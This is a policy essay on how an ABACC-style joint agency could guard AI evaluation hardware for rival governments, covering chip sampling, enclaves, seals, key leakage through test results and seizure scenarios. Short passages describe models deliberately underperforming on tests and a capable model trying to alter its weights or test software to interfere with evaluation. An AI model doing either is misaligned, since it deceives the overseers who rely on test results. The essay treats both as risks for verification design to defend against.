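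Suppose the custodian buys 100 chips and takes 20 apart. If the designer put a backdoor in every chip, the custodian needs to examine only one, provided the technicians recognise it. If someone has tampered with ten of the chips, there is about a 90 percent chance that the sample includes at least one of them. If they tampered with only one, the chance falls to 20 percent. Sampling works better for uranium, because a thief who wants enough for a bomb usually has to empty several containers, while a spy may need only one compromised chip.

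Harack and colleagues therefore see more promise in simpler devices placed around the AI chips, such as network equipment that records the traffic passing through it. Engineers from both sides could make these devices together on older production lines. The AI chips would remain suspect, but they could communicate only through equipment that both sides had inspected.

The building also needs to be checked. Baker and colleagues suggest inspecting it during construction, as the IAEA does with nuclear plants, to look for hidden rooms. The two sides could instead convert an existing building, but Harack and colleagues warn that having to verify every inch of it might offset some of the savings from conversion.

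### Is it still the same machine?

Once the hardware is in place, each side needs to know what software it is running. The enclave provides a signed fingerprint of the software, but the fingerprint alone doesn't show which program it belongs to. Trask and colleagues identify the program by using reproducible builds, which let anyone compile the public source code and get a bit-for-bit identical copy with the same fingerprint. Each side can compile the code itself and compare the fingerprints. Each side also sends the machine a fresh random number to include in its signed report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.

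Google's pilot fell short of this standard. Outsiders could read the operating system's source code but couldn't reproduce the finished version, because Google's build process used private signing keys. The processor's lowest layers of software were also closed, as they are on all such chips, so the testers had to trust the manufacturer.

Baker and colleagues doubt that today's chips deserve that much trust. They cite a graduate student who used a laptop to break an Intel security module in 2020, and Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's protections that became known in 2024. Rival governments have far more resources than a graduate student. A chip's designer can also normally sign updates to its basic software, so the two sides would have to revoke the designer's keys before relying on the machine.

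Physical monitoring can make up for some of this. Harack and colleagues propose overlapping cameras, microphones, radar and motion sensors, which could show that someone had touched the machine without showing what it was computing. But some sensors are a risk. Power readings taken a thousand times a second can leak data from a chip even while its encryption is working, so the custodian would have to release only totals or averages of these readings.

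They also suggest having the hardware respond to a cryptographic challenge every few seconds, which would leave little time to modify or replace it unnoticed. But AI chips break down often, so a missed response would be weak evidence of tampering. The custodian would need another source of evidence, such as a camera.

### Getting the right model into the machine

When the owner loads the weights, the tester's biggest worry is that they belong to a different model. The usual remedy is a cryptographic commitment, a short string that the owner calculates from the weights and hands over in advance. The string doesn't reveal the weights, but if the owner later loads a different file, it won't match the string.

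A commitment proves that the owner tested the model it had committed to, but not that the owner actually uses that model. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the same code and weights inside a protected environment both during the test and in everyday use, so that the tester could compare the two. The tester therefore needs evidence from the owner's data centres as well as from the custodian's machine.

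One way to get that evidence is to watch the traffic between a data centre's computers and the outside world, much like watching the pipes and valves at Resende. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a "Secure Gateway Device" that would capture this traffic for later checking. The device is so far a schematic design.

Both sides may also want to hide some of the code they load. The owner's code contains trade secrets, and the tester's code could reveal how the tester judges the answers. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code, provided the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. In their pilot, they decided rewriting Google's model code to meet this condition would take too much engineering work.

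### Running a test that one side may want to fail

In Trask and colleagues' procedure, the only special privilege of the party that starts the enclave is the ability to turn it off. This is harmless between partners, but a rival government could turn the enclave off to avoid the result if its model were about to fail a test. Rivals would therefore need to agree beforehand on how to interpret an interrupted test.

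Secure hardware also can't stop an owner from training its model to underperform. Keeping the questions secret helps. As another partial remedy, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests proving that the owner ran particular tests at regular intervals during training. A sudden drop in ability just before the official test would then look suspicious.

A capable model might also interfere with the test. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model tried to change its weights or the software around it, the fingerprint would stop matching and the machine would halt. But in the procedure they describe, the machine fingerprints each layer of software as it loads. It would presumably have to keep taking fingerprints to catch changes made after loading.

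Scale is also a problem. The Google pilot ran a small model on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, but the largest models need many processors working together. Trask and colleagues list encrypted clusters of that kind as their next step. The custodian of such a cluster would have to inspect many more chips and every connection between them.

The custodian also needs a way to judge the model's answers. Baker and colleagues consider fixed software, human auditors and AI auditors. Fixed software is the easiest for both sides to inspect in advance, but it can't follow up on a strange answer. A human auditor can follow up, but will remember what they see. An AI auditor could follow up and then have its memory wiped, which makes it attractive if both governments trust it, though they would probably want to inspect it as carefully as the model it audits.

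### How much can a result give away?

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If the machine released 10,000 written answers of 2,000 characters each, they would total 20 megabytes, or one fifty-thousandth of the size of the weights, so nobody could smuggle the whole model out through them.

But a spy may need to smuggle out only an encryption key, not the whole model. Suppose the owner sent the weights to the machine over an encrypted connection, and the tester's intelligence service recorded the traffic. The recording is useless without the key, which may be only 256 bits long. A test that reported a separate pass or fail for each of 1,000 questions would release up to 1,000 bits, so test code that somehow read the key could hide it in the pattern of results. Reporting a single pass or fail for the whole test would limit the release to one bit.

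This is a good reason to keep the result as short as possible, as Baker and colleagues recommend. They also recommend preventing the tester's code from reading the weights directly. Harack and colleagues suggest that a human assessor in a sealed building could transmit one bit per judgment, perhaps by raising a flag visible from far away.

However, the tester learns very little from a bare "fail". In the Google pilot, staff from AVERI, the testing organisation, decrypted and judged the model's answers themselves. That gave them much better evidence, but a government might refuse to allow this if the questions were about weapons and its model answered them well.

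### Leaving nothing behind

Clearing the machine should, in principle, be the easiest job. The processor creates a new memory key each time an enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops, so anything left in memory is unreadable. Software inside the enclave also encrypts whatever it writes to disk. If the two sides doubted that the encryption had worked, they could destroy the drives.

Harack and colleagues expect that both sides might also demand the right to wipe or destroy every memory device in the building without the other's consent, in case someone attacked it. That right would also let either side erase an unwelcome result before the machine released it. The custodian could reduce the temptation to do so by recording a signed result outside the machine as soon as the test finished.

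Assessors who have seen secret material are harder to clear than machines. Harack and colleagues mention barring them from working for any government or leading AI company for several years. They also describe an extreme version, in which assessors live and work in sealed locations for years, but they consider it unworkable in most cases. Even the milder rule would prevent the custodian from borrowing assessors from industry the way ABACC does.

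### Three ways to hold the hardware

Harack and colleagues would put the machine in what they call a neutral mutually verified data centre, controlled by a third country or an international institution. Both rivals would inspect it and share physical control, so that normally nothing could enter or leave unless both agreed. They favour a neutral host, or several hosts in different countries so that none could win concessions by threatening to shut down its data centre, though a host could still seize the building by force.

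They think construction could plausibly start at once, but they say the main obstacles are "security issues with no publicly-known robust solutions", and that letting two rivals verify the building would make these worse. For example, the safest building would have no outside connections, but that would also cut off the cameras and sensors the two governments rely on to watch it. The builders could therefore start with the walls while engineers worked on making the computers inside safe enough to use.

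Baker and colleagues divide custody differently, in what they call a trusted cluster. The tester supplies, secures and operates the chips. The owner controls the room around them, which may need metal shielding to block radio signals. The owner also supervises the operators, limits what the computers can send out, and checks that nobody leaves with a storage device.

This arrangement is clever because it lets each side guard against what it fears most. The tester can buy chips from suppliers it trusts, so it has less reason to worry about a faked result. The owner doesn't need to trust the chips as long as it can stop them from sending anything out. Still, the owner has to put its most valuable file into a rival's computers and rely on its own guards to find every way the file could get out. It may also have to rewrite its model's code to run on the tester's chips. Baker and colleagues list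 building such clusters among the problems that still need work.

The trusted cluster would support two of the six proposed layers of verification for AI agreements. The layers are security features inside AI chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. Each is meant to be able to expose a violation even if the others fail. The layers that rely on people could start soonest. They would also cover a gap in custody, because an employee might reveal that the model tested was not the one the company used, which no seal on the machine would show.

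Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors rely more on physical access and less on new technology, because they argue that access can often substitute for technical methods that aren't ready. The hardware could stay in the owner's data centres, where foreign inspectors would count the chips and install cameras. Governments could start doing this immediately.

Scher and Thiergart are probably right about finding chips and detecting tampering, which is also where ABACC has the most experience. Inspection helps less with a confidential test. An inspector beside a computer can see that nobody has opened it, but can't see which model it is running. Giving the inspector enough access to find out would expose the secrets the test is supposed to protect. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and say that work on it has to begin early. They are more optimistic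 about one version of a secure processor attached to existing AI chips, which they think engineers could design and test in less than two years.

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is more drastic. It would move the vast majority of AI chips into monitored facilities, partly so that other countries could more easily disable them if a government kept breaking the rules. A custodian that only ran tests would need a tiny fraction of those chips, and governments could accept it without giving up control of the rest.

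Much of the necessary technology is still immature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals depend on tools that don't yet exist "at governance grade", including ways to verify computations while keeping them private. Research money has also been scarce. Baker and colleagues identified $4.1 million in grants during 2024 for the kind of secure hardware that Scher and Thiergart favour, which is less than ABACC spends in a year.

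### Tests among friends

National AI institutes already test models, sometimes jointly. In 2024 the American and British institutes together tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Institutes also took part in the confidential tests described earlier, but the British trial used only five rows of data, and Singapore's institute partnered with the model's owner.

The institutes' international network consists mostly of American allies. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) lists the members as Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union's AI Office. China is not a member. Belfield thinks an international AI agency could grow out of this cooperation among allies.

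The network could work out common test methods, which rivals might later adopt. But its members have little experience of the hardest part of custody, which is protecting the hardware from tampering by a partner. The British institute, for example, doesn't have to assume that the American government will secretly open the machine and replace a chip.

### A comparison that nobody has worked out

Researchers often draw on nuclear history for ideas about AI, but rarely on the experience of Argentina and Brazil. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear lessons to AI. Many consider the IAEA as a model, and others discuss the Non-Proliferation Treaty or Cold War arms control, but Hatz's discussion of them doesn't mention ABACC. Nobody seems to have worked out in detail how an agency like ABACC would look after AI hardware.

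This may be partly because ABACC is unusual. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) analysed 99 verification mechanisms from 33 arms control agreements. In agreements between two parties, the parties sent their own inspectors 95 percent of the time. Inspectors who worked for an institution accounted for only about 5 percent, compared with 47 percent in agreements among larger groups. Someone researching how two rivals normally inspect each other would therefore find examples such as American officers at a Soviet missile factory, and might never come across ABACC.

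In the same data, institutional inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent directly by the parties. This would favour a joint agency for evaluation hardware, because a permanent body is better placed than a visiting delegation to maintain cameras and sensors for years. The agency might struggle to hire the right people, though. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

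Harack and colleagues take no position on whether AI agreements need an international institution. Baker and colleagues compare a rival government with a third party as the inspector. The owner would more readily believe that a third party wasn't there to steal its secrets, but a third party might take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence services. As a compromise, they suggest a national verification office that hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. Another compromise would be an agency that belongs to both rivals and has staff from each. Both governments could still use their own intelligence services to check its work.

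## How could an agency built like ABACC run an AI evaluation?

An agency built like ABACC could test AI models on a small computer cluster that neither state can open or operate alone. People from both states would have to guard the cluster whenever it held secrets, but they could seal the room and leave it unguarded for the rest of the year.

The agency described here is an illustration that no government has proposed, and most of its figures are round numbers to keep the sums simple. State B owns a model, and state A wants to use secret questions to test whether the model can give serious help with eight kinds of dangerous work, such as making a pathogen or attacking a power grid.

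### The agency and its room

A and B found the agency by treaty and copy most of ABACC's structure. The agency has a Commission with two members from each state, a Secretariat that pairs an officer from each state in every job, and technicians on loan from their usual employers. It owns eight servers with eight AI chips each. If each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, the cluster has about five terabytes, which is enough for a model with a trillion parameters. The design assumes that a secure enclave can cover all 64 chips, a capability that Trask and colleagues still listed as future work.

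The cluster stands in B because B has more to lose. B could not undo the theft of its weights, whereas A can write new questions if B reads the old ones. Harack and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an owner has to show that a highly sensitive military model follows fairly generic rules, but they also consider cases in which the tester's questions are just as sensitive. A neutral host might be better in those cases. A would also want a twin cluster at home for tests of its own models, since B is unlikely to accept one-way inspection.

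The building has two layers, an idea taken from the trusted cluster Baker and colleagues describe. B's guards control the outer room and search for storage devices on everyone who leaves. The cluster is in a metal-lined inner room with two locks on the door, one for each state. Only one data cable leaves the inner room. Two recorders, one built by A and one by B, log everything that passes through the cable, and an alarm goes off if their logs disagree. Harack and colleagues raise the possibility of using two independently designed recorders when neither side trusts the other's, and also suggest adding one from a credible third party.

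Scher and Thiergart estimate that methods that depend on a data centre both sides trust could take one to six years to be ready. They think simpler versions could be ready sooner if governments accept more inconvenience, such as on-site staff who have little contact with the outside world.

### What comes from ABACC

Most parts of the design have a counterpart at ABACC, but some of them fit loosely.

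| ABACC feature | Use in the illustration | Where the fit is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Joint-use equipment | Neither side can open or change the cluster alone | A shared camera doesn't hold secrets from both sides |
| Paired officers | Two operators must both approve every command | ABACC's pairs judge evidence and don't run a plant |
| Same-item sampling | Both sides examine the same chips, drawn at random from one batch | Two laboratories can share a powder sample, but not a chip |
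| On-premises examination | B's weights never leave B's territory | An inspector can read a drawing, but a computer has to run the weights |
| Independent conclusions | Each side writes its own report from a shared log | No outside body like the IAEA checks both |

The biggest departure from ABACC is in who runs the test. Nuclear inspectors have to ask a plant's staff to open a valve. If A's officers could likewise only ask B's staff to run the test, A would have to trust B's account of what the staff had done.

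Software offers a closer precedent for on-premises examination of AI than nuclear drawings do. Harack and colleagues point out that Microsoft and Huawei let governments examine sensitive source code in tightly controlled rooms. Those governments have to trust the company about which code its products contain, and A would similarly have to trust B about its weights.

### One test, from delivery to result

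An annex to the treaty would settle the procedure in advance, including what happens when someone objects.

| Step | Who is present | Seals and keys | What each side may record | If one side objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver the chips | One officer from each state | Both states' seals on every crate | Seal numbers and photographs | The crate goes back unopened |
| Examine a sample | Two technicians from each state | Both seals on the remaining chips | Identical copies of all images | The batch waits while the objector pays for a bigger sample |
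| Install the cluster | The same technicians and one officer from each state | Both seals on every server | Photographs and software fingerprints | The technicians replace the part |
| Load the secrets | One operator from each state | Both door keys, B's key to the weights and A's key to the questions | The time and the files' fingerprints | Either side cancels, and each takes its own drive away |
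| Run the test | One operator from each state at all times | Both operators' approval for any command | Alarms and total power use | Either side can stop the test, and the log names the side that did |
| Release the result | One operator from each state | The machine's signature | Eight passes or fails | The objection goes into the report, but the result still comes out |
| Clear the machine | Both operators and one technician from each state | Both seals back on the door | Serial numbers of destroyed drives | Either side can have more parts destroyed |

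**Delivery.** The officers seal the crates at the supplier's warehouse so that nobody can swap the chips on the way. The Quadripartite Agreement (in the text published by the Centre for International Law) similarly lets IAEA inspectors seal nuclear material travelling between Argentina and Brazil once it is ready for shipping. They can also check imports from other countries during unpacking, but Article 94 forbids them to delay it. The AI treaty should let the officers delay unpacking, because a few minutes alone with an open crate might be enough to swap a chip.

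**Sampling.** The agency buys 72 chips from one batch, takes eight apart and installs the other 64. To prevent either side from steering the choice of the eight, each could seal a random number in an envelope before the officers open either one. The officers then add the two numbers and use the total to pick the chips by a fixed rule. As long as one side chose its number at random, the other can't predict the outcome.

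The two states can't divide a chip between their laboratories, so technicians from both would have to examine it together at the same microscope and each take home a copy of the images. They might still disagree about what an image shows, but neither could claim that the other had looked at a different chip.

If someone had altered only one of the 72 chips, the sample would have a one in nine chance of including it. The design therefore relies mainly on the metal-lined room and the recorders, which should keep an altered chip from sending anything out. The chip could still give false answers. To check for these, the agency could repeat some questions on chips from another supplier, as Baker and colleagues suggest for detecting backdoors that the suppliers haven't coordinated.

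The side that asks for extra checks should pay for them, much as the IAEA pays under Article 17 when its inspectors request additional measurements in Argentina or Brazil. This would discourage either side from delaying a test with repeated requests.

**Installation.** The technicians also need a way to recognise each server later. Harack and colleagues mention that chips can be identified cheaply by sticking glitter on them and photographing the pattern, which is hard to reproduce. The agency could do the same across the screws of each server and give both states a copy of the photograph.

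**Loading.** B brings the weights on one encrypted drive, and A brings the questions on another. The decryption keys travel separately. Each side encrypts its key so that only this machine can unlock it, a method Harack and colleagues describe for data centres with no outside connection. Someone who stole both a drive and its key in transit could not read either one.

B's people can escort A's people as far as the inner door. Article 87 gives Argentina, Brazil and ABACC a similar right to accompany IAEA inspectors, provided the escorts don't delay the inspectors.

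The operators check that the fingerprint of the weights matches the one B gave A months earlier. The match doesn't show that B uses this model, so A still needs evidence from B's own data centres.

**Running the test.** A program that both sides have inspected asks the model the questions and grades its answers. The operators see a progress bar and any alarms, but not the questions or answers, so they have to trust the program's grading.

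The machine releases its result as eight bits, one pass or fail for each kind of dangerous work. A learns much more from this than from a single verdict, but hidden code that had stolen B's 256-bit key would still need at least 32 tests to leak all of it. B can prevent this by using a new key for each test.

Harack and colleagues warn that a spy might hide data in details that look like noise, such as the last digits of a timestamp. The result should therefore come out at a fixed time, say noon the next day, in a fixed format. It reaches both recorders at once, so neither side can keep it from the other.

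### Objections and reports

Each side's power to object shrinks as the test goes on. Before loading, either side can cancel freely, because it may have noticed a real security problem. During the test, either side can still stop the machine, but everyone will know who did. Once the test has finished, an objection is more likely to be about an unwelcome result, so neither side can withhold the result.

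The rule also keeps the Commission out of the test. The Commission could deadlock, just as ABACC's could, and a deadlock during the test would help whichever side wanted to stop it. The Commission still has to approve the annex beforehand. If its members can't agree, no test takes place, but nobody has handed over any secrets.

Once the machine is clear, the officers from A and B write separate reports and attach the same signed log. If the test paused for 40 minutes, B's officers might blame a cooling fault, while A's officers might write that B's operator asked for the pause just after an alarm. The two governments can then argue about one log entry instead of the whole test.

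The reports would probably stay confidential. Under Article 5, the IAEA needs a decision by its Board and the consent of the states directly concerned to publish even summarised information about Argentina's or Brazil's nuclear material. B would have good reason to want the same protection, since a public "fail" on pathogens would show terrorists which model to steal.

### Should people guard the room all year?

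Guarding the room all year with one person from each state, on three eight-hour shifts every day, would take:

*2 people × 3 shifts × 365 days = 2,190 person-shifts a year*

ABACC used 543 inspector-days in 2024 for all its facilities in both countries, so one room would take about four times as much work. The units are roughly comparable, because ABACC presumably counts days much as the Quadripartite Agreement does, which defines a day of inspection as one inspector with access to a plant for up to eight hours.

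ABACC's system of borrowing engineers couldn't cover the 2,190 shifts a year. Its inspectors averaged about ten days each in 2024, so the agency would need about 220 of them. But the shifts amount to only about ten full-time jobs, if each person works 220 shifts a year. At the $80,000 to $130,000 a year that Andersson Sundén and colleagues give for international inspectors, salaries would total roughly $1 million. Putting two guards from each state on every shift, so that one could take a break, would raise that to about $2 million, which two rich governments could easily afford.

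The better argument against permanent guards is that they spend thousands of hours beside the machine. An intelligence service might bribe or threaten any of them, and watching a silent room for months is dull enough to make people careless.

Sealing the room between tests avoids most of this. Suppose the agency runs one test a month and each test opens the room for five days. Guards from both states stay for those five days, and a pair of officers makes one surprise visit a month to check the seals:

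*12 tests × 5 days × 6 person-shifts + 12 visits × 2 people = 384 person-shifts a year*

This is less than a fifth of the work of guarding the room all year, and less than ABACC's total for 2024. The sum excludes technicians, whom the agency would need either way.

The nuclear rules make a similar distinction. Article 78 limits the IAEA's routine inspections of a sealed store to 50 inspector-days a year. For plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, the limit is at least 450. Inspectors at a sealed store mostly check that it is still sealed, while the material in a working plant keeps moving.

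Seals reveal a break-in but don't stop one, which is enough between tests, when the cluster holds no weights or questions. If B breaks in then, A needs to find out before the next test, and it can do so by checking a seal and a camera. During a test, someone might already have copied the secrets by the time A found out. The agency should therefore pay for guards during tests and rely on seals between them.

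The seals have to work every time, though, because a break-in that nobody notices would compromise every later test. A camera that sends an alarm when the door opens would help, much as ABACC's equipment reports its own faults to Rio de Janeiro. B would have to allow that signal to leave the building.

### A broken seal

Two officers arrive for a surprise visit and find the seal on the inner door broken. B says a pipe burst and a plumber had to get in.

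The Secretariat should tell both governments that day, without waiting to find out whether the plumber was real. Article 66 likewise requires ABACC to send the IAEA a special report without delay if the containment around nuclear material has unexpectedly changed so that someone could have removed the material, even if there is no sign that anyone did.

The officers then stop all tests. In a nuclear plant, inspectors could measure the uranium again and perhaps find that everything was still there. The agency has no such check for chips it wants to keep using, so the safest course is to replace all 64. At $30,000 each, the price Baker and colleagues cite for an Nvidia H100, that would cost about $1.9 million, more than a third of ABACC's yearly budget.

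That makes it easy for B to sabotage an awkward test by sending another plumber to break a seal and so postpone it. The treaty should make the host pay for new chips whenever someone breaks a seal on its territory, and the agency should keep a sealed spare set in A. B would still gain a delay of some days or weeks, but A would know that B had gained it.

The design only reveals this break-in, but it prevents the worst consequence, because no new secrets go into a machine that someone may have altered. A broken seal on a server during a test would be more serious, because the operators could cut the power at once but couldn't undo any copying that had already happened.

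### A walkout

B's operator leaves the room halfway through a test and doesn't come back. B's government says that it has lost confidence in the agency.

A's operator can't take advantage of this. Every command needs two approvals, so he can't open a file or change the test. If he tries to leave with a drive, B's guards will search him. The machine can still finish the test because the operators have already approved it, and the result will reach both recorders at noon the next day.

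B can prevent that by stopping the machine openly or by cutting the building's electricity, which it controls. A generator inside the inner room could keep a short test going, but B could probably find another way to stop it, since no design can force a state to let a rival finish a test on its territory.

The treaty can penalize stopping the test, though. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspection regimes can presume that a state that refuses to cooperate is hiding a violation, and that an AI agreement could make the refusal a violation. A softer rule might work better, since B could have a real reason to stop, such as evidence that A's code was stealing B's weights. The treaty could give B ten days to show its evidence and agree to a new test. If B refused, the agency would record a fail.

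B might also walk out before a test or withdraw from the agency. Under the rules, nobody can open the inner door without B's people, so the cluster would go unused, and A would lose its tests but no secrets. If the treaty required six months' notice of withdrawal, as ABACC's does, both sides would have time to empty the room together.

The two approvals prevent one side from exploiting the other's absence. Either side can still walk out, but the log clearly records which one left.

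### Seizure by the host

B's soldiers enter the building during a test and force the inner door.

The AI agency's treaty can make this illegal. The treaty that set up a joint body for the British, Italian and Japanese fighter-aircraft project (Japan's official gazette, 2024) makes the body's premises "inviolable" and protects its property from legal process, with some exceptions. The IAEA's agreement on privileges and immunities (reprinted in East Germany's law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1975) covers property in the IAEA's custody as well as property it owns. The AI agency would need a clause like the IAEA's, because the questions on its machine belong to A.

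These clauses would help against a court order or an overeager police officer, but they wouldn't stop soldiers. Harack and colleagues compare a jointly controlled site to an embassy, which its own state usually defends, but conclude that every verification scheme has to assume the host can take the site by force.

The remaining protection is technical. If someone opens the door without both keys, a switch cuts the power and the processors lose the encryption keys to their memory. The soldiers would find encrypted drives and 64 chips. Harack and colleagues also mention hardware that stops working after a theft, similar to the locks that prevent unauthorised use of some nuclear weapons. That is hardly worth adding here, because 64 chips would add little to what a state with large data centres already has, and both sides would have to inspect the hidden lock too.

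Because the cluster stands in B, the soldiers can't steal any weights that B doesn't already have. They might get A's questions if the switch failed, or if B's engineers had found a way to read the memory first. A's weights would be equally safe in the twin cluster in A. This is the main advantage of testing each model in its owner's territory.

A would also know about an open seizure within minutes and would disregard any result. B would gain more from a fake emergency, such as a gas leak that forced everyone out of the building for two hours. The nuclear rules cover a similar situation. Under Article 74, ABACC can conclude that unusual circumstances require limits on the IAEA's access, but the two must then promptly arrange another way for the IAEA to do its job.

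The AI agency should treat every evacuation as a broken seal. The operators cut the power before they leave, the test doesn't count, and the chips are shredded. This rule would occasionally waste $1.9 million because of a real gas leak, but without it B could fake a leak to get two hours alone with the machine.

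## Which features of the nuclear case do not carry over to AI?

Two differences weaken the comparison with ABACC the most. Accounting can reveal missing nuclear material but not copied model weights, and neither the United States nor China has agreed to let the other inspect its AI. Designers could probably work around most of the other differences, though some solutions would be expensive.

### Copied weights leave no gap

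If a thief takes 25 kilograms of uranium from a plant, inspectors can look for the shortfall. This method does not work for AI model weights, because a thief can copy a terabyte of them and leave the owner's file and its fingerprint unchanged. An inspector could truthfully report that nothing was missing, but the report would be almost worthless as evidence that no one had stolen the weights.

AI chips are also harder to trace than uranium. Border guards can detect the radiation from nuclear material, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out, but chips emit no such radiation.

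The usual answer is to count chip use instead of the weights. Baker and colleagues prefer chips because they take up far more space than stored data or algorithms and have fewer other uses than electricity. An hour of chip time is like a kilogram of uranium in that nobody can use it twice.

Scher and Thiergart describe how the accounting might work. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did. Inspectors check the register, for example by re-running some of the declared jobs on a computer that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that too few hours are left over for a forbidden training run:

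*unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours − verified chip-hours*

Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips all year, for a total of 87.6 million chip-hours, and inspectors verify 95 percent of them. About 4.4 million chip-hours remain unverified. In 2024, Belfield described 10^26 calculations as the standard size at which a training run attracts extra scrutiny. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second, a run of that size takes about 69 million chip-hours, so this data centre could not have done it in secret. But 16 such data centres could do it by pooling their unverified hours.

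Chip accounting is much weaker against a stolen model. A trillion-parameter model fits in the memory of 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each, so a thief could run a copy on two ordinary servers. Hatz notes a similar concern in Sastry and others (2024), who saw no direct nuclear parallel to the release of trained weights.

Because model weights can be copied, an agency that tried to account for them would fail. An agency that only runs tests on a machine in its custody doesn't have to prove that no other copy of the model exists. It has to keep its own copy from leaking, and the tester has to find out by other means whether the owner really uses that model.

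### Nothing to see in a data centre

Nuclear inspectors can learn a lot about a plant's purpose by measuring how enriched its uranium is. Inspectors at an AI data centre would find no physical traces that distinguish permitted computations from prohibited ones, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025). Chips used to answer customers' questions could be training a forbidden model a day later.

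Engineers could make the difference easier to see. Hatz cites Hickey (2024), who draws this lesson from the 1987 INF Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips, perhaps 128 at a time, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to the outside. The slow connection could carry text answers, but not the huge updates that groups exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors could then check the cables without looking at the computation.

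Joint custodians of AI evaluation hardware would still need to know what a permitted model can do. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) distinguishes physical checks, which don't require an inspector to be as capable as whoever he inspects, from judgments of capability, which do. An ABACC inspector can measure enrichment without knowing how to build a centrifuge. But a tester who wants to know whether a model can design a pathogen has to recognise a good design and notice if the model is holding back.

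A joint agency can leave most of this problem to the tester, who writes the questions and the grading program. The agency's officers only have to protect the machine. Testers might get help from an AI system that both sides trusted, but Scher and Thiergart say this would require the technology to develop favourably.

### A warning that comes too late

ABACC and the IAEA try to detect missing uranium before anyone can turn it into a bomb. The IAEA estimates that making the bomb would take between a week and a year, depending on the material, and other governments can use that time to demand an explanation or go to the Security Council. A thief who copies a model's weights already has the finished product, so detecting the theft an hour later doesn't help much.

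*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* concludes that inspectors will need technology that monitors computations in real time and ideally prevents violations. It says controls built into AI chips are possible in principle but may take several years to develop and deploy.

Designers could also make theft slower. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so copying it through a line that carries a million bits a second would take:

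*8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days*

The slow connections that Scher and Thiergart propose for preventing secret training would also hinder spies. A test machine that releases only eight bits is even safer against spying.

That leaves people as the easiest way to get data out, because a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte. Someone stealing a significant quantity of reactor fuel would need to move nearly two tonnes. Searching people at the door therefore matters far more for AI than for a fuel factory.

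A stolen model loses value as better ones appear, while uranium-235 lasts for hundreds of millions of years. This may reassure a company worried about competitors, but it is less reassuring when the concern is weapons, because a model that can help make a pathogen today will still be able to do so in ten years.

### Experts with something to take home

ABACC borrows engineers from the nuclear industry because they know how the plants work. An AI agency could get the same expertise by borrowing engineers from American and Chinese developers, but the risk of leaks would be much greater, because an engineer might overhear a training method that fits in two sentences and try it at his own company the following week. A nuclear engineer who memorised the shape of a neighbour's centrifuge would still need special materials, a workshop and years of trials to build one.

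Keeping secrets away from the inspectors would be safer than relying on their honesty. If the operators see only a progress bar and any alarms, they can't learn much about the model. The agency could therefore recruit operators from outside the AI companies, perhaps from banks or universities that run secure computers.

A joint AI agency would still need a few specialists who could recognise a backdoor in a chip or a dangerous line of test code. A test cluster needs so few people that the agency could employ these specialists permanently and bar them from joining a developer for some years after they leave. But their knowledge would gradually go out of date, which is less of a problem for ABACC's inspectors because they go back to their regular jobs.

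### Rules for last year's technology

AI changes faster than nuclear power and its safeguards. Nuclear power stations run for decades, and ABACC and the IAEA used the same auditing program from 2004 until 2020. AI developers may replace their best model within months, and chipmakers release new generations every year or two, so a chip that took an agency three years to approve would be obsolete by then.

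This is less serious for a test machine than for most AI equipment. The machine doesn't have to be fast, so it can use older chips as long as the model fits in their memory and the software still runs. Even replacing all 64 chips in the hypothetical cluster every year would cost less than $2 million a year. The treaty could set out the principles and let technicians from both countries revise the details. Either side could delay a revision, so the old procedure should stay in force until both accept a new one.

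The computation limits in an agreement may become outdated before the hardware does. Scher and Thiergart list progress in algorithms among the core difficulties of verification, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. A limit of 10^26 calculations might rule out dangerous models when negotiators write it but allow them two years later. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb will not halve every year, so the IAEA can leave its significant quantities unchanged for decades.

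### Unequal rivals

Argentina and Brazil had comparable nuclear programmes and no bombs, so they could trade visits on roughly equal terms.

The United States has a large lead over China in chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the best AI chip China could buy with a licence was still the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought China was "probably many years behind" in making its own. That week the Commerce Department tightened the rules on advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. American companies also lead in models, but probably only by months.

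This imbalance makes reciprocal inspections harder to arrange. An American inspector in a Chinese data centre might learn how good Chinese chips are, which would help Washington write tighter export controls. China could reasonably regard such a visit as espionage.

Shared test hardware avoids part of this problem because the agency can install the same chips in both countries. American rules would allow China to buy a cluster of 64 H200s if Washington granted the licence. But a Chinese developer that had built its model for Chinese chips would have to adapt it, and might suspect that an American-designed chip contained a backdoor.

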